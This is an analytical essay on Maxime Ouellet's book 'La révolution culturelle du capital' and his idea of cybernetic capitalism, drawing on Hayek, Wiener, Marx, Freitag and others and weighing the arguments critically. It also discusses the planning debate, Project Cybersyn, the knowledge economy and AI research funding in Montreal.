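# Maxime Ouellet's "La révolution culturelle du capital" (2016) and the idea of cybernetic capitalism

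## How the book argues that capital has absorbed culture

*La révolution culturelle du capital* ("The Cultural Revolution of Capital") is a work of social theory by Maxime Ouellet, who teaches at the media school of the Université du Québec à Montréal (UQAM). The Montreal press Écosociété published it in 2016, with a subtitle that translates as "Cybernetic capitalism in the global information society". Ouellet argues that capital once depended on a culture and political institutions it had not created, and that it now governs both. In his view, computing and cybernetics made this possible. Cybernetics is the postwar science of control and communication in machines, organisms and organisations, and its basic ideas are information and feedback.

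The book comes out of a Quebec current of critical theory that formed around the sociologist Michel Freitag (1935–2009), who also taught at UQAM. Critical theory, as the Frankfurt School philosophers Max Horkheimer and Theodor Adorno practised it, measures a society against the ideals it professes. Freitag added an account of how shared symbols and institutions hold societies together. In 2014 Ouellet and the philosopher Éric Martin edited *La tyrannie de la valeur* ("The Tyranny of Value"), a collection that presented this current alongside "value critique", a reading of Marx whose best-known exponent in English is the historian Moishe Postone. Value critics object primarily to the form wealth takes under capitalism, and only secondarily to how it is distributed.

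Martin Blais, in his 2017 review *De la pertinence de la pensée marxiste*, identified six aims in the book. Ouellet wants to show that Marx's concepts still fit capitalism after its industrial phase, to survey capitalist society since the cybernetic revolution, and to explain changes in culture without reducing them to economics. He draws on ideas from outside Marxism to do this. He also criticizes much of the contemporary left, including cultural studies and postmodernism, for abandoning the analysis of political conflict or of capitalism as a system. Finally, he argues that people can leave capitalism behind.

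### The year 1984

The publisher's summary opens with the year 1984, the title of Orwell's novel about a totalitarian state. That year, the United States began to deregulate telecommunications. Ouellet sees this as the transition to what is usually called the "global information society", a term he treats critically. Apple also launched the Macintosh that year, with the slogan "It was about time a capitalist made a revolution."

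Ouellet (2009) had already written about the advertisement in which the computer stands beside Marx's *Capital* and books by Engels, Mao, Trotsky and Lenin, in *Esquisse d’une approche culturelle de l’économie politique internationale*. In a second Apple advertisement of that year, an athlete in the colours of the American Olympic team throws a hammer at Big Brother. Ouellet takes the target to be the state. He argues that people could identify domination with the state in the postwar decades of mass production and state regulation, but that with Big Brother gone, domination has no identifiable source. Walter Wriston, the former head of Citicorp, used the same image in 1997, writing that information technology had reversed Orwell's scenario so that citizens watched Big Brother. Ouellet thinks that such advertisements work less by selling a product than by inviting viewers to recognise themselves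 in a role. He adds that a new technology cannot take hold until a change in symbols has justified it.

The two advertisements can illustrate a change that took decades, but they cannot date it to 1984. The main event in US telecommunications that year was the break-up of AT&T, which settled an antitrust suit, and the federal regulator had let competitors into long-distance service years before. Ouellet's own dates also vary. Ouellet (2021), in *Baudrillard et la critique de l’économie politique*, identifies the founding act of today's capitalism as Richard Nixon's decision in 1971 to end the dollar's convertibility into gold, while Ouellet (2024), in *Misère de la théorie critique des algorithmes*, goes back to the cybernetics of the Second World War.

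### Value and fetishism

The book's argument rests on Marx's theory of value, which begins by distinguishing concrete from abstract labour. Concrete labour is the activity itself, such as weaving or baking. Abstract labour is the same work considered only as a quantity that makes its product exchangeable for any other, and value is the form of wealth that this quantity measures. The quantity depends on the average time a product takes to make in a given society, regardless of how long its maker spent. Marx's example is the English hand-loom weaver. When power looms halved the time needed to turn yarn into cloth, an hour of hand weaving came to count as half an hour. The weaver had to work faster, change trades or go hungry, even though nobody had given him an order.

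Following Postone, Ouellet treats abstract labour as a kind of social bond. In capitalism it ties people's work together, as custom and direct command did in earlier societies. The resulting domination is impersonal, and it limits what people can do without wholly determining it. On this reading, Marx thought value and labour in this sense belonged only to capitalist society, whereas Smith and Ricardo wrote as if they belonged to every society. Ouellet (2020), in *Marx et la critique de la technique*, lists some of the conditions for abstract labour: the end of the guilds' protections, the enclosure of English farmland, and a popular belief in human equality, without which nobody could regard a weaver's hour and a baker's hour as the same kind of labour.

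Commodity fetishism is Marx's term for the way relations between people appear in capitalism as relations between things. Ouellet argues that value and money are "real abstractions", meaning that they exist in what people do and not only in what they think. He therefore disagrees with the many older Marxists who explained fetishism as false consciousness, an illusion that hides exploitation. On his reading, understanding value does not make it go away, since a tenant who has studied *Capital* still has to pay rent. Value also organises production. A mill makes cloth because cloth sells, and it stops when cloth does not sell, even if people need it to keep warm.

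Most economists today reject the labour theory of value, and a reader who agrees with them will not accept all of this step. But it remains true that people in market societies depend on strangers through prices that none of them controls, whatever sets those prices.

### The economy as something people imagine

Orthodox Marxists placed culture in a "superstructure" that rests on a material "base". Ouellet replaces this model with the "social imaginary" of Cornelius Castoriadis (1922–1997), a Greek-French philosopher who had broken with Marxism. The social imaginary is the set of shared meanings through which a society creates its institutions. These meanings are real, though neither nature nor logic dictates them. People must come to see limitless growth as worth seeking before they build firms, banks and schools around it. In the passages that Ouellet quotes, Castoriadis says that the economy,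 which passes for the most rational part of modern life, shows the dominance of the imaginary most clearly. Everything in it serves efficiency, but that leaves open whom the efficiency benefits and what it is for.

On this view, culture helps make the economy. Castoriadis would say that capitalist culture and *homo economicus*, the calculating individual of economic theory, fit each other, not that either produced the other. In the 2024 article, Ouellet adds an example from the historian of technology Lewis Mumford. The pharaohs built the pyramids with very simple tools because they had organised people into a "megamachine", so the idea of society as a machine came before metal machines. The example shows that organisation can advance before technology does. It is weaker support for the claim that the *idea* came first, since the idea and the labour gangs may have appeared together.

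Value arises in exchange whether or not anyone has a theory of it, whereas an economist's model changes practice only if traders and officials act on it. Ouellet describes the cybernetic picture of the market as a theory that bankers put to work, yet he also says that it continues the impersonal domination of value. It may, but the link is historical and does not follow from the concept of value. Blais, who admired the book's construction, complained that Ouellet uses "fetishism", "cybernetics" and "dialectic" loosely, and the loose usage weakens the argument here.

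### What Freitag's institutions do, and what replaces them

Ouellet (2021), in *Pour une théorie critique de la gouvernance algorithmique et de l’intelligence artificielle*, draws on Freitag to explain what capitalism threatens. People act within shared meanings, and their actions maintain or change those meanings. Freitag uses "mediation" for whatever stands between individuals and gives their actions common meaning. Language is the first mediation. A particular language carries a people's sense of what is decent or owed, so Ouellet denies that computer code can replace it.

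On this base, modern societies built law and politics, and with them a recognised capacity to remake their own institutions, which earlier societies lacked. Freitag called this "the institutionalisation of the capacity for institutionalisation". A parliament, for example, makes rules and also embodies a rule about how to make and unmake them. Citizens can argue in public about the goals of their common life and then write them into law.

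Freitag calls the capacity to set a general norm *power*, and he contrasts it with *control*, the capacity to act on conduct directly, without law or politics in between. A speed limit is an exercise of power. Drivers can read it, break it, dispute it in court or campaign to change it. A device that caps the engine's speed according to traffic data is a form of control. It may save more lives than a speed limit, but it gives the driver no rule to obey or dispute.

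The book's central claim is that value has displaced these mediations. The 2020 article on Marx gives the clearest account of how this could happen. Ouellet argues that capital starts from things it did not produce, such as craft skill and scientific knowledge, and expands by taking them over and rebuilding them to suit accumulation. His best example is science. Marx could write that the laws of electromagnetism, once discovered, cost industry nothing, because researchers worked outside the factory and manufacturers freely used what they found. Research now has its own performance indicators and division of labour, and Ouellet says that culture in general has changed in the same way.

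Value alone cannot explain the displacement, though, because it developed alongside modern law and parliaments and coexisted with them for a long time. Ouellet's explanation is cybernetics, which entered economics through Friedrich Hayek's picture of the market as a processor of information. If prices already carry the information that matters, public argument about ends is only noise. The publisher's summary states without qualification that cybernetic communication becomes the supreme regulator of social practice and that the law of market value replaces all other norms. In *L'empire de la communication*, Ouellet (2017) explains that people lose the ability to debate the gap between how things are and how the law holds they ought to be. A system that derives its norms from measured behaviour closes that gap, which leaves the debate without a subject.

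### The new man

According to the publisher, capital is thereby producing the "new man" that earlier totalitarian regimes only fantasised about. Ouellet (2015), in *Cybercapitalisme et totalitarisme*, identifies this new man with the "cybernanthrope", a figure the Marxist philosopher Henri Lefebvre described in 1967. The cybernanthrope thinks of himself as an information processor, taking in signals and computing a response. In Lefebvre's account, he invests only in certainties and rations his energy to avoid waste. This is a "parody of self-management" because, Ouellet argues, a person who reduces life to data becomes easier to steer. The totalitarianism Ouellet has in mind needs no party, because market rationality spreads into every sphere while political institutions weaken.

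In the 2009 article, Ouellet sees signs of this change in Quebec banking. He argues that the citizen who once debated the direction of society becomes an investor who manages his economic, cultural and reputational "capital" as a firm would. One National Bank advertisement carried two slogans, "My money is working" and *Épargnez-vous*, a pun on "spare yourself" and "save yourself" in the sense of saving money. Ouellet sees in it a person who has become a thing to put aside for later.

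The reading is clever, but it shows only how banks wanted to address their customers. Finding out how many customers came to think of themselves this way would take surveys or interviews. Lefebvre also described his cybernanthrope seventeen years before the Macintosh, so the new man cannot be a product of personal computers. He fits better with another of Ouellet's claims, that large corporations were already using advertising to plan consumption in the postwar decades.

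### "Cybernetic capitalism" and the quarrel over technology

In a note to the 2021 essay on Baudrillard, Ouellet defines cybernetic capitalism as the integration of cybernetic mechanisms into the various sectors of an economy that others wrongly call "post-industrial". The term lets him connect the information multinationals behind online platforms with computerised biology and algorithmic trading. He did not coin it, and in the note he credits a 1988 chapter by Kevin Robins and a 2015 article by Michael Peters. In the other 2021 article, he names Frank Webster as Robins's co-author and cites work by Peters and colleagues from 2009. He prefers the term to Shoshana Zuboff's "surveillance capitalism" because Zuboff, in his view, separates recent events from the longer history of the corporation.

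The definition helps a researcher know where to look, but it sets no threshold for calling capitalism cybernetic. A thermostat is a cybernetic mechanism, and factories had thermostats long ago. In 2009, Ouellet used a narrower wording, in which capitalism becomes cybernetic when the purpose of the market is to reduce the "noise" that disturbs price signals. That wording is more useful because some capitalist economies would not meet it.

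The book also criticises both enthusiasm for technology and fear of it, arguing that the real changes belong to political economy. The 2020 article includes among the enthusiasts many Marxists, including Lenin, who thought that the machinery of large-scale capitalism would serve socialism once it changed hands. Ouellet replies with Marx's history of the factory. In the first workshops, craftsmen worked side by side much as before. Manufacture then split each craft into separate tasks, and workers no longer understood the whole process. Only then could machines take over the tasks, with the worker as an appendage. On this account, the worker's subordination is part of the machine's design, so it continues under a new owner.

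The other camp includes readers of Martin Heidegger such as Jean Vioulac, who argue that modern technology completes a Western way of thinking that began with Plato. Ouellet asks why, if that is so, the project of mastering the world by calculation took more than twenty centuries to materialise. Market exchange was marginal in antiquity. This fear of technology also leaves people with nothing to do, as Heidegger's remark that only a god can save us shows. Ouellet wants societies to limit technology and slow it down, but his position is not midway between the two camps. By 2024 he openly doubted that further technical and economic development could emancipate anyone.

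### Whether Marx and Freitag fit together

The two halves of the argument come from thinkers who disagree about politics. Freitag sees modern law and parliaments as the means by which a society governs itself. The young Marx saw the state as people's own collective power, alienated from them and ruling over them. If Marx was right, cybernetics has at most replaced one alienated form with another, and little has been lost. Ouellet gives a reason to agree with Marx. He quotes him to the effect that value presupposes a belief in human equality, and he calls the bourgeois revolution a necessary condition of capitalism, so the institutions that Freitag prizes helped bring value into being.

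In the 2020 article, Ouellet concedes that Marx had trouble thinking positively about public institutions. He also criticizes Postone, who holds that nothing lies outside capital, for leaving himself no norm by which to restrain it. Ouellet writes that limits on capital have to draw on norms that societies formed outside it. He finds some support in *Capital*, where Marx says that capital has no regard for the worker's health unless society compels it. Marx was writing about the working day, which Parliament had shortened by law against the wishes of most mill owners. Law can therefore restrain the market, even though it can also serve it by making people formally equal and their labour exchangeable.

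Ouellet can argue both that the law of value is replacing other norms and that capital should be limited, but only if the replacement is incomplete. His call for limits depends on norms from outside capital that are still strong enough to limit it. His claim about replacement therefore has to describe a tendency, although the publisher's summary presents it as close to an accomplished fact.

### What could count against the displacement claim

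New legislation does not by itself refute the claim. Ouellet argued in 2009 that governments had reorganised social relations on cybernetic lines and that private financial networks had grown with their approval, so the state had not retreated before the market. In 2016, the year the book appeared, the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation. This looks like a counterexample, because legislators debated a general norm and imposed it on some of the richest companies in the world. A defender of the book can reply that the regulation merely organises a market in data, with individual consent as the condition of entry. That may be correct, but if every law that restrains firms is found to serve them, no law could count against the claim.

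Freitag's distinction between power and control allows a better test, one field at a time. On welfare benefits, for example, Ouellet would be wrong if published rules still decided cases, if claimants could contest a decision with reasons and sometimes win, and if legislators could scrap an automated system at real cost to the companies that run it. He would be right if decisions followed scores whose criteria nobody had debated, and appeals changed nothing. Researchers can check these things, but they would also need to know how benefit offices worked before computers, because Ouellet describes modern politics as an ideal type. In 2024 he wrote that its institutions allowed critical distance "at least in principle", and comparing the principles of 1950 with the practice of 2016 would show a decline whatever had happened in between.

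## What the history of cybernetics and of Hayek's economics shows

Ouellet's account of how capital displaced public argument starts from "The Use of Knowledge in Society", a 1945 article by the Austrian economist Friedrich Hayek (1899–1992), then at the London School of Economics. In 2017, Ouellet wrote in the Quebec magazine *Liberté* that the cultural revolution of capital can be traced to the theory of knowledge in that article. He reads the article and cybernetics as parts of a single change in how people think about knowledge.

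### Guns, nerves and information

Ouellet's *La dialectique ou l'organisation* (2021) presents cybernetics as a science of the Cold War, when the American military sought scientists' help with decisions in complex situations. Drawing on the historian Steve Heims, Ouellet adds that many Americans then regarded Marxist ideas as dangerous, and that cybernetics offered an alternative to critical social theory. Critical theorists had wanted to overcome the oppositions of modern life, such as that between subject and object, through political action. Cyberneticians described both sides as systems that exchange information, so the opposition disappeared from the theory. Ouellet objects most to comparing the brain to a computer, which he calls fallacious because it reduces intelligence to solving problems and leaves out meaning.

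In *Cybernetics* (1948), the mathematician Norbert Wiener traced the field to the Second World War. A shell takes so long to reach an aircraft that the gunner has to aim at where the aircraft will be. Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict that position from the statistics of the aircraft's past course. The work drew their attention to feedback, in which the difference between the intended and the actual movement becomes a new input that corrects the movement. They suspected that people also use feedback when they pick up a pencil. They asked the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth whether any patients overshot and then swung back and forth, as a badly adjusted steering engine does. He told them about purpose tremor, which often accompanies an injury to the cerebellum. Wiener took this as confirmation that one theory could cover nerves and machines, and in 1947 the group named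 the field cybernetics, after the Greek word for steersman.

The Cold War cannot explain why cybernetics began, though it may explain why the field spread. It also doesn't account well for Wiener, who refused military work during those years, according to the 1989 edition of his *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

Ouellet is right that cyberneticians made information the measure of organisation. Wiener's unit is a single decision between two equally probable alternatives, so a message that picks out one of eight equally likely possibilities carries three units. He treated the amount of information in a system as a measure of its order, and entropy as a measure of its disorder. The amount of information in a message depends on how improbable the message is, not on its meaning, so a false weather report can carry as much information as a true one. Ouellet's complaint about meaning therefore has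 a basis in the definition. But engineers left meaning out to design telephone lines and filters, which did not require them to believe that conversation has no meaning.

### The dispute over socialist planning

Hayek's article belongs to a debate that another Austrian, Ludwig von Mises, had begun in 1920. Mises argued that a socialist state could not calculate rationally because, without markets for factories and raw materials, it would have no prices for working out which use of them was cheapest. In the 1930s the Polish economist Oskar Lange replied that planners could find those prices by trial and error. For example, they would set a price for steel and tell managers to expand output until the cost of producing one more tonne equalled that price. If factories then ordered twelve million tonnes and the mills offered ten, the planners would raise the price and keep adjusting it until supply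 matched demand. Lange took the procedure from standard economic theory, in which markets move towards equilibrium by the same kind of trial and error.

Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, answered that this theory solves for the best allocation by assuming that everybody's preferences and resources are known, when nobody has those data. The knowledge is scattered in pieces that often contradict each other. A shipper knows which tramp steamers are sailing half empty, and a manager knows that a machine is standing idle. Such knowledge cannot reach a planner as statistics, because statisticians have to lump together things that differ in place and quality. Hayek granted that a body of experts might command scientific knowledge best, but he thought local knowledge is useful only if the people who have it make the decisions or take an active part in them.

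These people also need some information about the rest of the economy, and Hayek uses tin to show how little they need to know. Suppose a mine closes, or somebody finds a new use for the metal. Tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. A cannery then uses less tin, perhaps by switching to another material. Switching raises demand for the substitute, whose users economise in turn, and the effect spreads to substitutes for the substitute. Tens of thousands of people use tin more sparingly, though hardly any know the cause and nobody has given an order.

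The tin example is a good argument against planning without prices, but not against Lange's proposal, since his planners would also notice the shortage and raise the price. Hayek had answered Lange in a 1940 article, where he argued that officials would revise prices too seldom and for overly broad categories, while traders can reprice a particular lot at once. Ouellet is too generous in calling Hayek's reply fatal to market socialism, because it rests on how quickly and in how much detail officials can set prices, and computers could change both.

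### From the price of tin to the uses of ignorance

Ouellet draws four conclusions from Hayek's argument. The market is a huge informational machine, similar to an algorithm, and the people in it process its signals. It therefore has a greater cognitive capacity than any individual or political community. A community that tries to grasp the whole and plan it will end in totalitarianism. So society has an interest in promoting a degree of ignorance to help the market work well.

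Hayek did compare the market to a machine. He writes that it is "more than a metaphor" to describe the price system as machinery for registering change or as a system of telecommunications, and he likens producers to an engineer watching a few dials. The word "algorithm" is Ouellet's, although in *Liberté* he credits Hayek with the comparison. Economists who sympathise with Hayek use it too. Samuel Bowles, Alan Kirman and Rajiv Sethi, whose work the Santa Fe Institute has summarised, write of his "market algorithm". The word is misleading in one respect, because a computer runs an algorithm by following fixed steps, whereas Hayek insists that production continues because people make deliberate adjustments every day, as when one supplier steps in after another fails to deliver.

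Hayek's 1945 article gives less support to the idea that the market knows more than anyone. Hayek says that prices bring about the result that one mind with all the information might have reached. But he adds that the adjustments are probably never perfect, and on his account the knowledge stays with the shippers and managers. Ouellet argues that neoliberals reduce knowledge to information without meaning, yet Hayek was defending knowledge too particular to put into figures. It is the price that leaves things out, since a cannery can learn from it that it should save tin, but not whether a flooded mine or an arms programme has made tin scarce.

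"The Use of Knowledge in Society" contains no warning about totalitarianism. In it, Hayek asks which system makes fuller use of knowledge, and he welcomes that the remaining disagreements have become intellectual rather than political. The warning comes from *The Road to Serfdom*, published the year before. A reader may reasonably combine the two works, but a claim about what officials do with power needs its own evidence, which the article's tin example does not provide.

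Ouellet has more evidence for his claim about ignorance. Hayek marvels at how little people need to know, and he quotes the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's remark that civilisation advances as people can do more things without thinking about them. A defender can answer that Hayek was describing a limit, not recommending one. Patients who take antibiotics without knowing any chemistry benefit from other people's knowledge without becoming more ignorant themselves. Hayek also didn't want facts to stay hidden. In a 1968 lecture quoted by economists on VoxEU, he called competition a "procedure for discovering facts" that would otherwise remain unknown or unused. For example, a trader who finds out why tin has become more expensive can profit from that knowledge.

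This defence works for buying and selling, but not for making laws. A cannery can use less tin without knowing why tin is scarce. Citizens deciding whether to allow tin from mines that use forced labour need to know which mines do, and they cannot learn that from the price. A parliament can also ban forced labour without knowing everything that every cannery knows. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge leaves more room for politics than Ouellet's four steps suggest, and Bowles and his co-authors also conclude that it does not necessarily imply laissez-faire.

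### What Ouellet takes from Mirowski

Much of Ouellet's reading comes from Philip Mirowski, an American historian of economics. In a chapter of *[Méta]morphoses numériques de la culture et des médias*, edited by George and Hübner (2017), Ouellet, André Mondoux and Marc Ménard cite Mirowski for the claim that Hayek wrote the "manifesto" of the cybernetic revolution in economics. In *Liberté*, Ouellet also takes from Mirowski the paradox that a society that thinks of the market as an information processor ends up promoting ignorance. In 2021, citing Mirowski's joint work with Edward Nik-Khah, he says that neoliberals used this argument in the 1980s to dismantle the education system and the public regulation of the media.

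Nik-Khah and Mirowski, in *The Ghosts of Hayek in Orthodox Microeconomics* (2019), are more careful about dates. They find that Hayek held three views of knowledge over his career. In the 1940s he thought that planners would find dispersed knowledge difficult, but not impossible, to collect. Around the time of *The Sensory Order*, his 1952 book on psychology, he came to think that much knowledge is tacit, meaning that people cannot put it into words, as most cyclists cannot explain how they balance. Ouellet uses the word "tacit" in describing the debate of the 1940s, before Hayek held this view. Hayek later came to treat reasoning itself as largely unconscious. Nik-Khah and Mirowski explain the political implication that if people cannot plan even their own learning, it would be arrogant of them to plan an economy. In his last book, in 1988, Hayek admitted that he had taken too long to state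 his theory of dispersed information. Ouellet's claims about the market's superior knowledge and the usefulness of ignorance fit Hayek's later views much better than those he held in 1945.

### Wiener on markets, and Hayek on cybernetics

Hayek's article appeared three years before Wiener's book. Lewis (2016), in *Purposeful behaviour, Expectations, and the Mirage of Social Justice*, concludes from Hayek's drafts and published works that Hayek wrote the article before he became familiar with cybernetics.

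Wiener disagreed with Hayek about markets, and much of his criticism resembles Ouellet's. He describes the belief that free competition regulates itself as an official article of faith in the United States, and he rejects it. He treats the market as a game, in the sense of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's mathematical theory. The theory often picks out a definite line of play for two players, but when there are many, they form and betray coalitions, and the outcome is usually unstable. "There is no homeostasis whatever," Wiener writes, using the biologists' word for the way a body keeps conditions such as its temperature steady, and he points to booms and slumps. He thought small communities regulate themselves better because people who cheat their neighbours have to go on living among them. In large communities, he argued, the wealthy control the newspapers and radio stations that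 ought to help society correct itself. Wiener wanted a society based on values other than buying and selling, and he took his worries about automation to American union leaders.

Wiener also doubted that cybernetics had much to offer the social sciences. When the anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to work on society, he objected that social conditions don't stay constant long enough to provide adequate statistics. Steel figures from before and after the Bessemer process, for instance, describe two different industries. Wiener feared that cybernetics would add to the power of the unscrupulous, and others may still have used it to serve the market, but they had to find their argument for free markets elsewhere.

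Hayek read the cyberneticians after 1945. Lewis compares the drafts of *The Sensory Order* and finds that Hayek took from the British psychologist Kenneth Craik the idea that the brain builds a model of the world on which it can try out actions, and from Wiener and others the idea that negative feedback guides movement. Hayek used the vocabulary of cybernetics in his writings on the market only from 1968, and Lewis counts twelve such passages. Lewis sees these mostly as a "presentational gloss" on ideas that Hayek already had. Hayek said that Adam Smith had used the idea of negative feedback long before.

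Lewis makes one exception, which helps Ouellet's case. A thermostat works by registering the gap between the actual and desired temperatures. Hayek argued in the 1970s that a market likewise coordinates people's plans by disappointing some of their expectations, including what they expect to earn. If weavers' pay falls, the fall moves some of them into other work, and a government that restored their pay in the name of justice would stop the mechanism from working. Hayek concluded that the notion of social justice does not apply to what markets produce. This fits Ouellet's general claim about cybernetics, because Hayek uses a cybernetic idea to treat a shared norm, fair pay, as not worth debating. Ouellet would do better to start his genealogy from *Law, Legislation and Liberty*, the trilogy in which Hayek made this argument, than from the article about tin.

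### Cybernetics for socialists

Socialists used cybernetics as well. Soviet writers at first denounced it as a bourgeois pseudoscience, but mathematicians and engineers rehabilitated it after Stalin's death in 1953. By the early 1960s the Communist Party was promoting it as a planning tool. Viktor Glushkov, who directed an institute of cybernetics in Kyiv, proposed a national computer network to carry economic data between factories and planners. The leadership never funded the full network, and ministries built separate systems that often could not work together.

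Lange wrote in an essay published posthumously in 1967 that a computer could solve the planners' equations in less than a second, and he called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He compared the market to a computer more plainly there than Hayek did in anything he wrote in 1945. Lange's planners of the 1930s, who correct a price whenever they observe a shortage, also resemble a thermostat more closely than Hayek's traders do.

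In 1971, Salvador Allende's government in Chile brought in the British management consultant Stafford Beer to design a system for its nationalised industries. Project Cybersyn linked factories to Santiago by telex, and a computer program searched their production figures for unusual changes. When it found one, it alerted the factory's managers first, and they had time to fix the problem before the alert went to the level above. The design left many decisions to people on the spot, as Hayek had urged, but it relied on production figures instead of prices. Officials used the telex network to keep goods moving during a strike by truck owners in October 1972. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project before it could be tested in ordinary times.

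Ouellet has a reply to such cases. In 2021 he criticised socialists for treating technology as neutral when they hope to take over the systems of the big digital firms and replace price signals with democratic feedback. He also wrote that Lange only wanted to distribute wealth more fairly and left value itself in place. One could say the same of Soviet planners, who kept wages and money. But this reply weakens his explanation, because if cybernetics served both those who suppressed markets and those who extended them, it cannot explain why market value, rather than the plan, replaced other norms in the West.

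### Hayek's market and Galbraith's corporation

Hayek's account of the market is hard to reconcile with that of the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, another of Ouellet's authorities. In *The New Industrial State* (1967), Galbraith argued that large firms plan demand. A modern product takes years of preparation and heavy investment in technology (his example was the Ford Mustang), so the firm cannot risk leaving the outcome to consumers and uses advertising to secure demand. If he was right, prices reveal much less about what people wanted before the advertising.

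In 2015 Ouellet reconciled Hayek's and Galbraith's accounts by treating Hayek's, in which markets regulate themselves through free choice, as the ideology and Galbraith's as the practice. Corporations "programme" people's interests so that they freely choose what the industrial system has to sell, which makes technocracy and liberty paradoxically compatible. The 2017 chapter goes further and holds that planning inside corporations has replaced the market as the link between people's activities. In 2021 Ouellet explained why neoliberal thinkers described the firm itself as a set of contracts between individuals. By the late 1970s the large corporation had undermined the case for capitalism as a system of markets, and this description restored it.

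Hayek knew of the difficulty. In 1945 he called monopoly, which delegates planning to organised industries, a halfway house that few people like when they see it. In 1961 he responded to an earlier book by Galbraith, pointing out that people learn most of their tastes from others, including those for music and literature. He argued that this does not make the tastes worthless and that no single producer controls them. Ouellet's reconciliation works as long as Hayek's theory only hides what corporations do, but it fails when Ouellet also uses the theory to describe how capitalism now operates, because a firm that could fix demand in advance would not need the market to process information.

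### From shared words to causes

*Céline Lafontaine, L'empire cybernétique* (Jean Robillard, 2005), a review of a book that Ouellet cites, raised a related difficulty. In the book, the sociologist Céline Lafontaine traced cybernetic concepts through structuralism, systems theory and postmodernism. Robillard admired her analyses but objected that showing theories are related cannot by itself prove a claim about social history, such as the claim that military and foundation money determined how far cybernetics spread.

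The objection applies to Ouellet too. Hayek and Wiener both wrote about communication and adjustment in the 1940s, but they had come to the subject separately. Hayek's influence on later economists is better documented. Liberty Matters' *Knowledge Lost in Information* (2017), an essay friendly to Hayek, credits the planning debate with inspiring much of the economics of information, including Leonid Hurwicz's mechanism design, the study of rules that lead self-interested people to a chosen result. Nik-Khah and Mirowski, who are hostile to Hayek, agree that he was influential and connect each of his three views of knowledge with a school of economists who design markets. They also show that people give such credit loosely, noting that the Nobel laureate Eric Maskin calls Hayek a guiding influence without giving a single specific example.

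Market design is also Ouellet's best example of a theory that changed practice. He argues that mainstream economists took from Hayek the idea of the market as an artificial intelligence, which they could then program. This departs from Hayek, who admired the price system as something that nobody had designed. Ouellet quotes Alvin Roth, who shared the 2012 Nobel prize in economics, as saying that computerised markets will require designers to write more of the details into code. Roth himself helped to build exchanges for kidney patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them, and surgeons now transplant kidneys according to an algorithm's matches. But nobody pays for the kidneys. Congress outlawed their sale in 1984, and in 2007 amended the law to make clear that such exchanges were legal. The programmers therefore worked within a norm that legislators had debated and written down.

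## What the "knowledge economy", finance and online platforms show

Since the 1990s, policymakers have used the phrase "knowledge economy" for an economy in which knowledge is the main source of growth. Ouellet agrees that something has changed, but he thinks the phrase hides what happened to knowledge. In his 2017 *Liberté* article, he writes that knowledge in the modern sense was a person's ability to understand things critically and as a whole. Neoliberals reduced it to information, which a firm can own, price and sell. A doctor, for example, can hand a buyer a patient's test results but not her own judgement about the patient.

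### A new test of knowledge

Ouellet takes his account of how such a society judges knowledge from the philosopher Jean-François Lyotard, who wrote *La condition postmoderne* (1979) as a report for Quebec's council of universities. Lyotard argued that people no longer believed the "grand narratives" that had once justified science, such as the progress of reason or the emancipation of the workers. The new test was "performativity", or efficiency, which Ouellet sums up as how much something costs and how much it brings in.

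Ouellet accepts this diagnosis but rejects Lyotard's hope that open access to databases would let people invent new ways of arguing. He replies that postmodern thinkers cannot resist the test of efficiency because they too treat truth as a matter of usefulness. This is unfair to Lyotard, who also held that scientists advance by disrupting the rules their colleagues agree on, which managers cannot plan for.

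In *University Transformations and the New Knowledge Production Regime in Informational Capitalism*, Ouellet and Martin find the same test in research policy. In 1994 Michael Gibbons, whom they describe as a World Bank consultant, and his co-authors contrasted two ways of producing knowledge. In the older one, scientists judge whether each other's findings are true. In "Mode 2", findings must prove useful in practice outside the university. Gibbons and his co-authors meant to add usefulness to scientists' judgement rather than replace it, so the policy departs less from the older way than Ouellet and Martin suggest.

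### Patents, brands and brains

Martin and Ouellet (2010), in *La gouvernance des universités dans l'économie du savoir*, argue that knowledge is by nature a public good and incompatible with the market. Only one person at a time can use a hammer, but a pupil who knows the multiplication tables does not stop a classmate from using them. Copying knowledge also costs almost nothing. New ideas depend on old ones, so a firm that keeps a result secret prevents other researchers from building on it.

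That conclusion goes too far. Two companies can use the same drug formula at the same time, but a court can forbid one of them to use it. Whether a firm can sell knowledge depends on law as well as on the nature of knowledge. Patent law also requires the holder to publish the invention, and the protection usually ends after twenty years.

Their second argument concerns how investors price intangible assets such as research, brands and "human capital", the skills of a workforce treated as an investment. Investors base the price on a forecast of future profits. Nike, for instance, manages its brand while subcontractors in poorer countries make its shoes. A better example comes from Quebec, where the government licensed private firms to run subsidised daycare at $7 a day. A licence more or less guaranteed a supply of children, so firms bid for the licences themselves and paid more when they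 expected more income. This fits Martin and Ouellet's claim that such firms depend on monopoly rather than competition, but it is an odd illustration of a knowledge economy, because the buyers were paying for a privilege granted by the state rather than for knowledge.

They also report that intangible assets make up 75 to 90 per cent of the market value of listed companies, and more than 90 per cent for Microsoft and Amazon. Analysts usually calculate such figures by subtraction. If a company has no debts, $20 million of physical assets and shares worth $80 million, the other $60 million, or 75 per cent, counts as intangible. If the shares rise to $200 million, the proportion reaches 90 per cent, even if the company's knowledge hasn't changed. The figure is therefore good evidence for Martin and Ouellet's claim that share prices depend on expectations, but it is poor evidence that knowledge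 has replaced physical production. Amazon still spent about $83 billion on property and equipment in 2024. Spending is a better measure of the change, and it does support their view. The World Intellectual Property Organization reported in 2025 that investment in intangibles had grown more than three times as fast as investment in physical assets since 2008.

Ouellet's main recent example of a university serving business is artificial intelligence in Montreal. In *La dialectique ou l'organisation*, he lists investments there by Facebook, Google, Microsoft, IBM and Thales, alongside $320 million over five years in Quebec's 2019 budget. He argues that the companies leave the public to pay for basic research, then patent the promising results or hire the people trained through that research. Joëlle Pineau, the McGill researcher who ran Facebook's Montreal laboratory, said the laboratory's aim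 was fundamental research, not better products. Ouellet thinks this suits the companies too, since open research trains the specialists they compete for. He is convincing about recruitment, but to show the same for patents he would need to count who owns the patents that came out of publicly funded laboratories. He also describes a $950 million federal programme as money for AI "superclusters", although only one of the five clusters specialised in AI.

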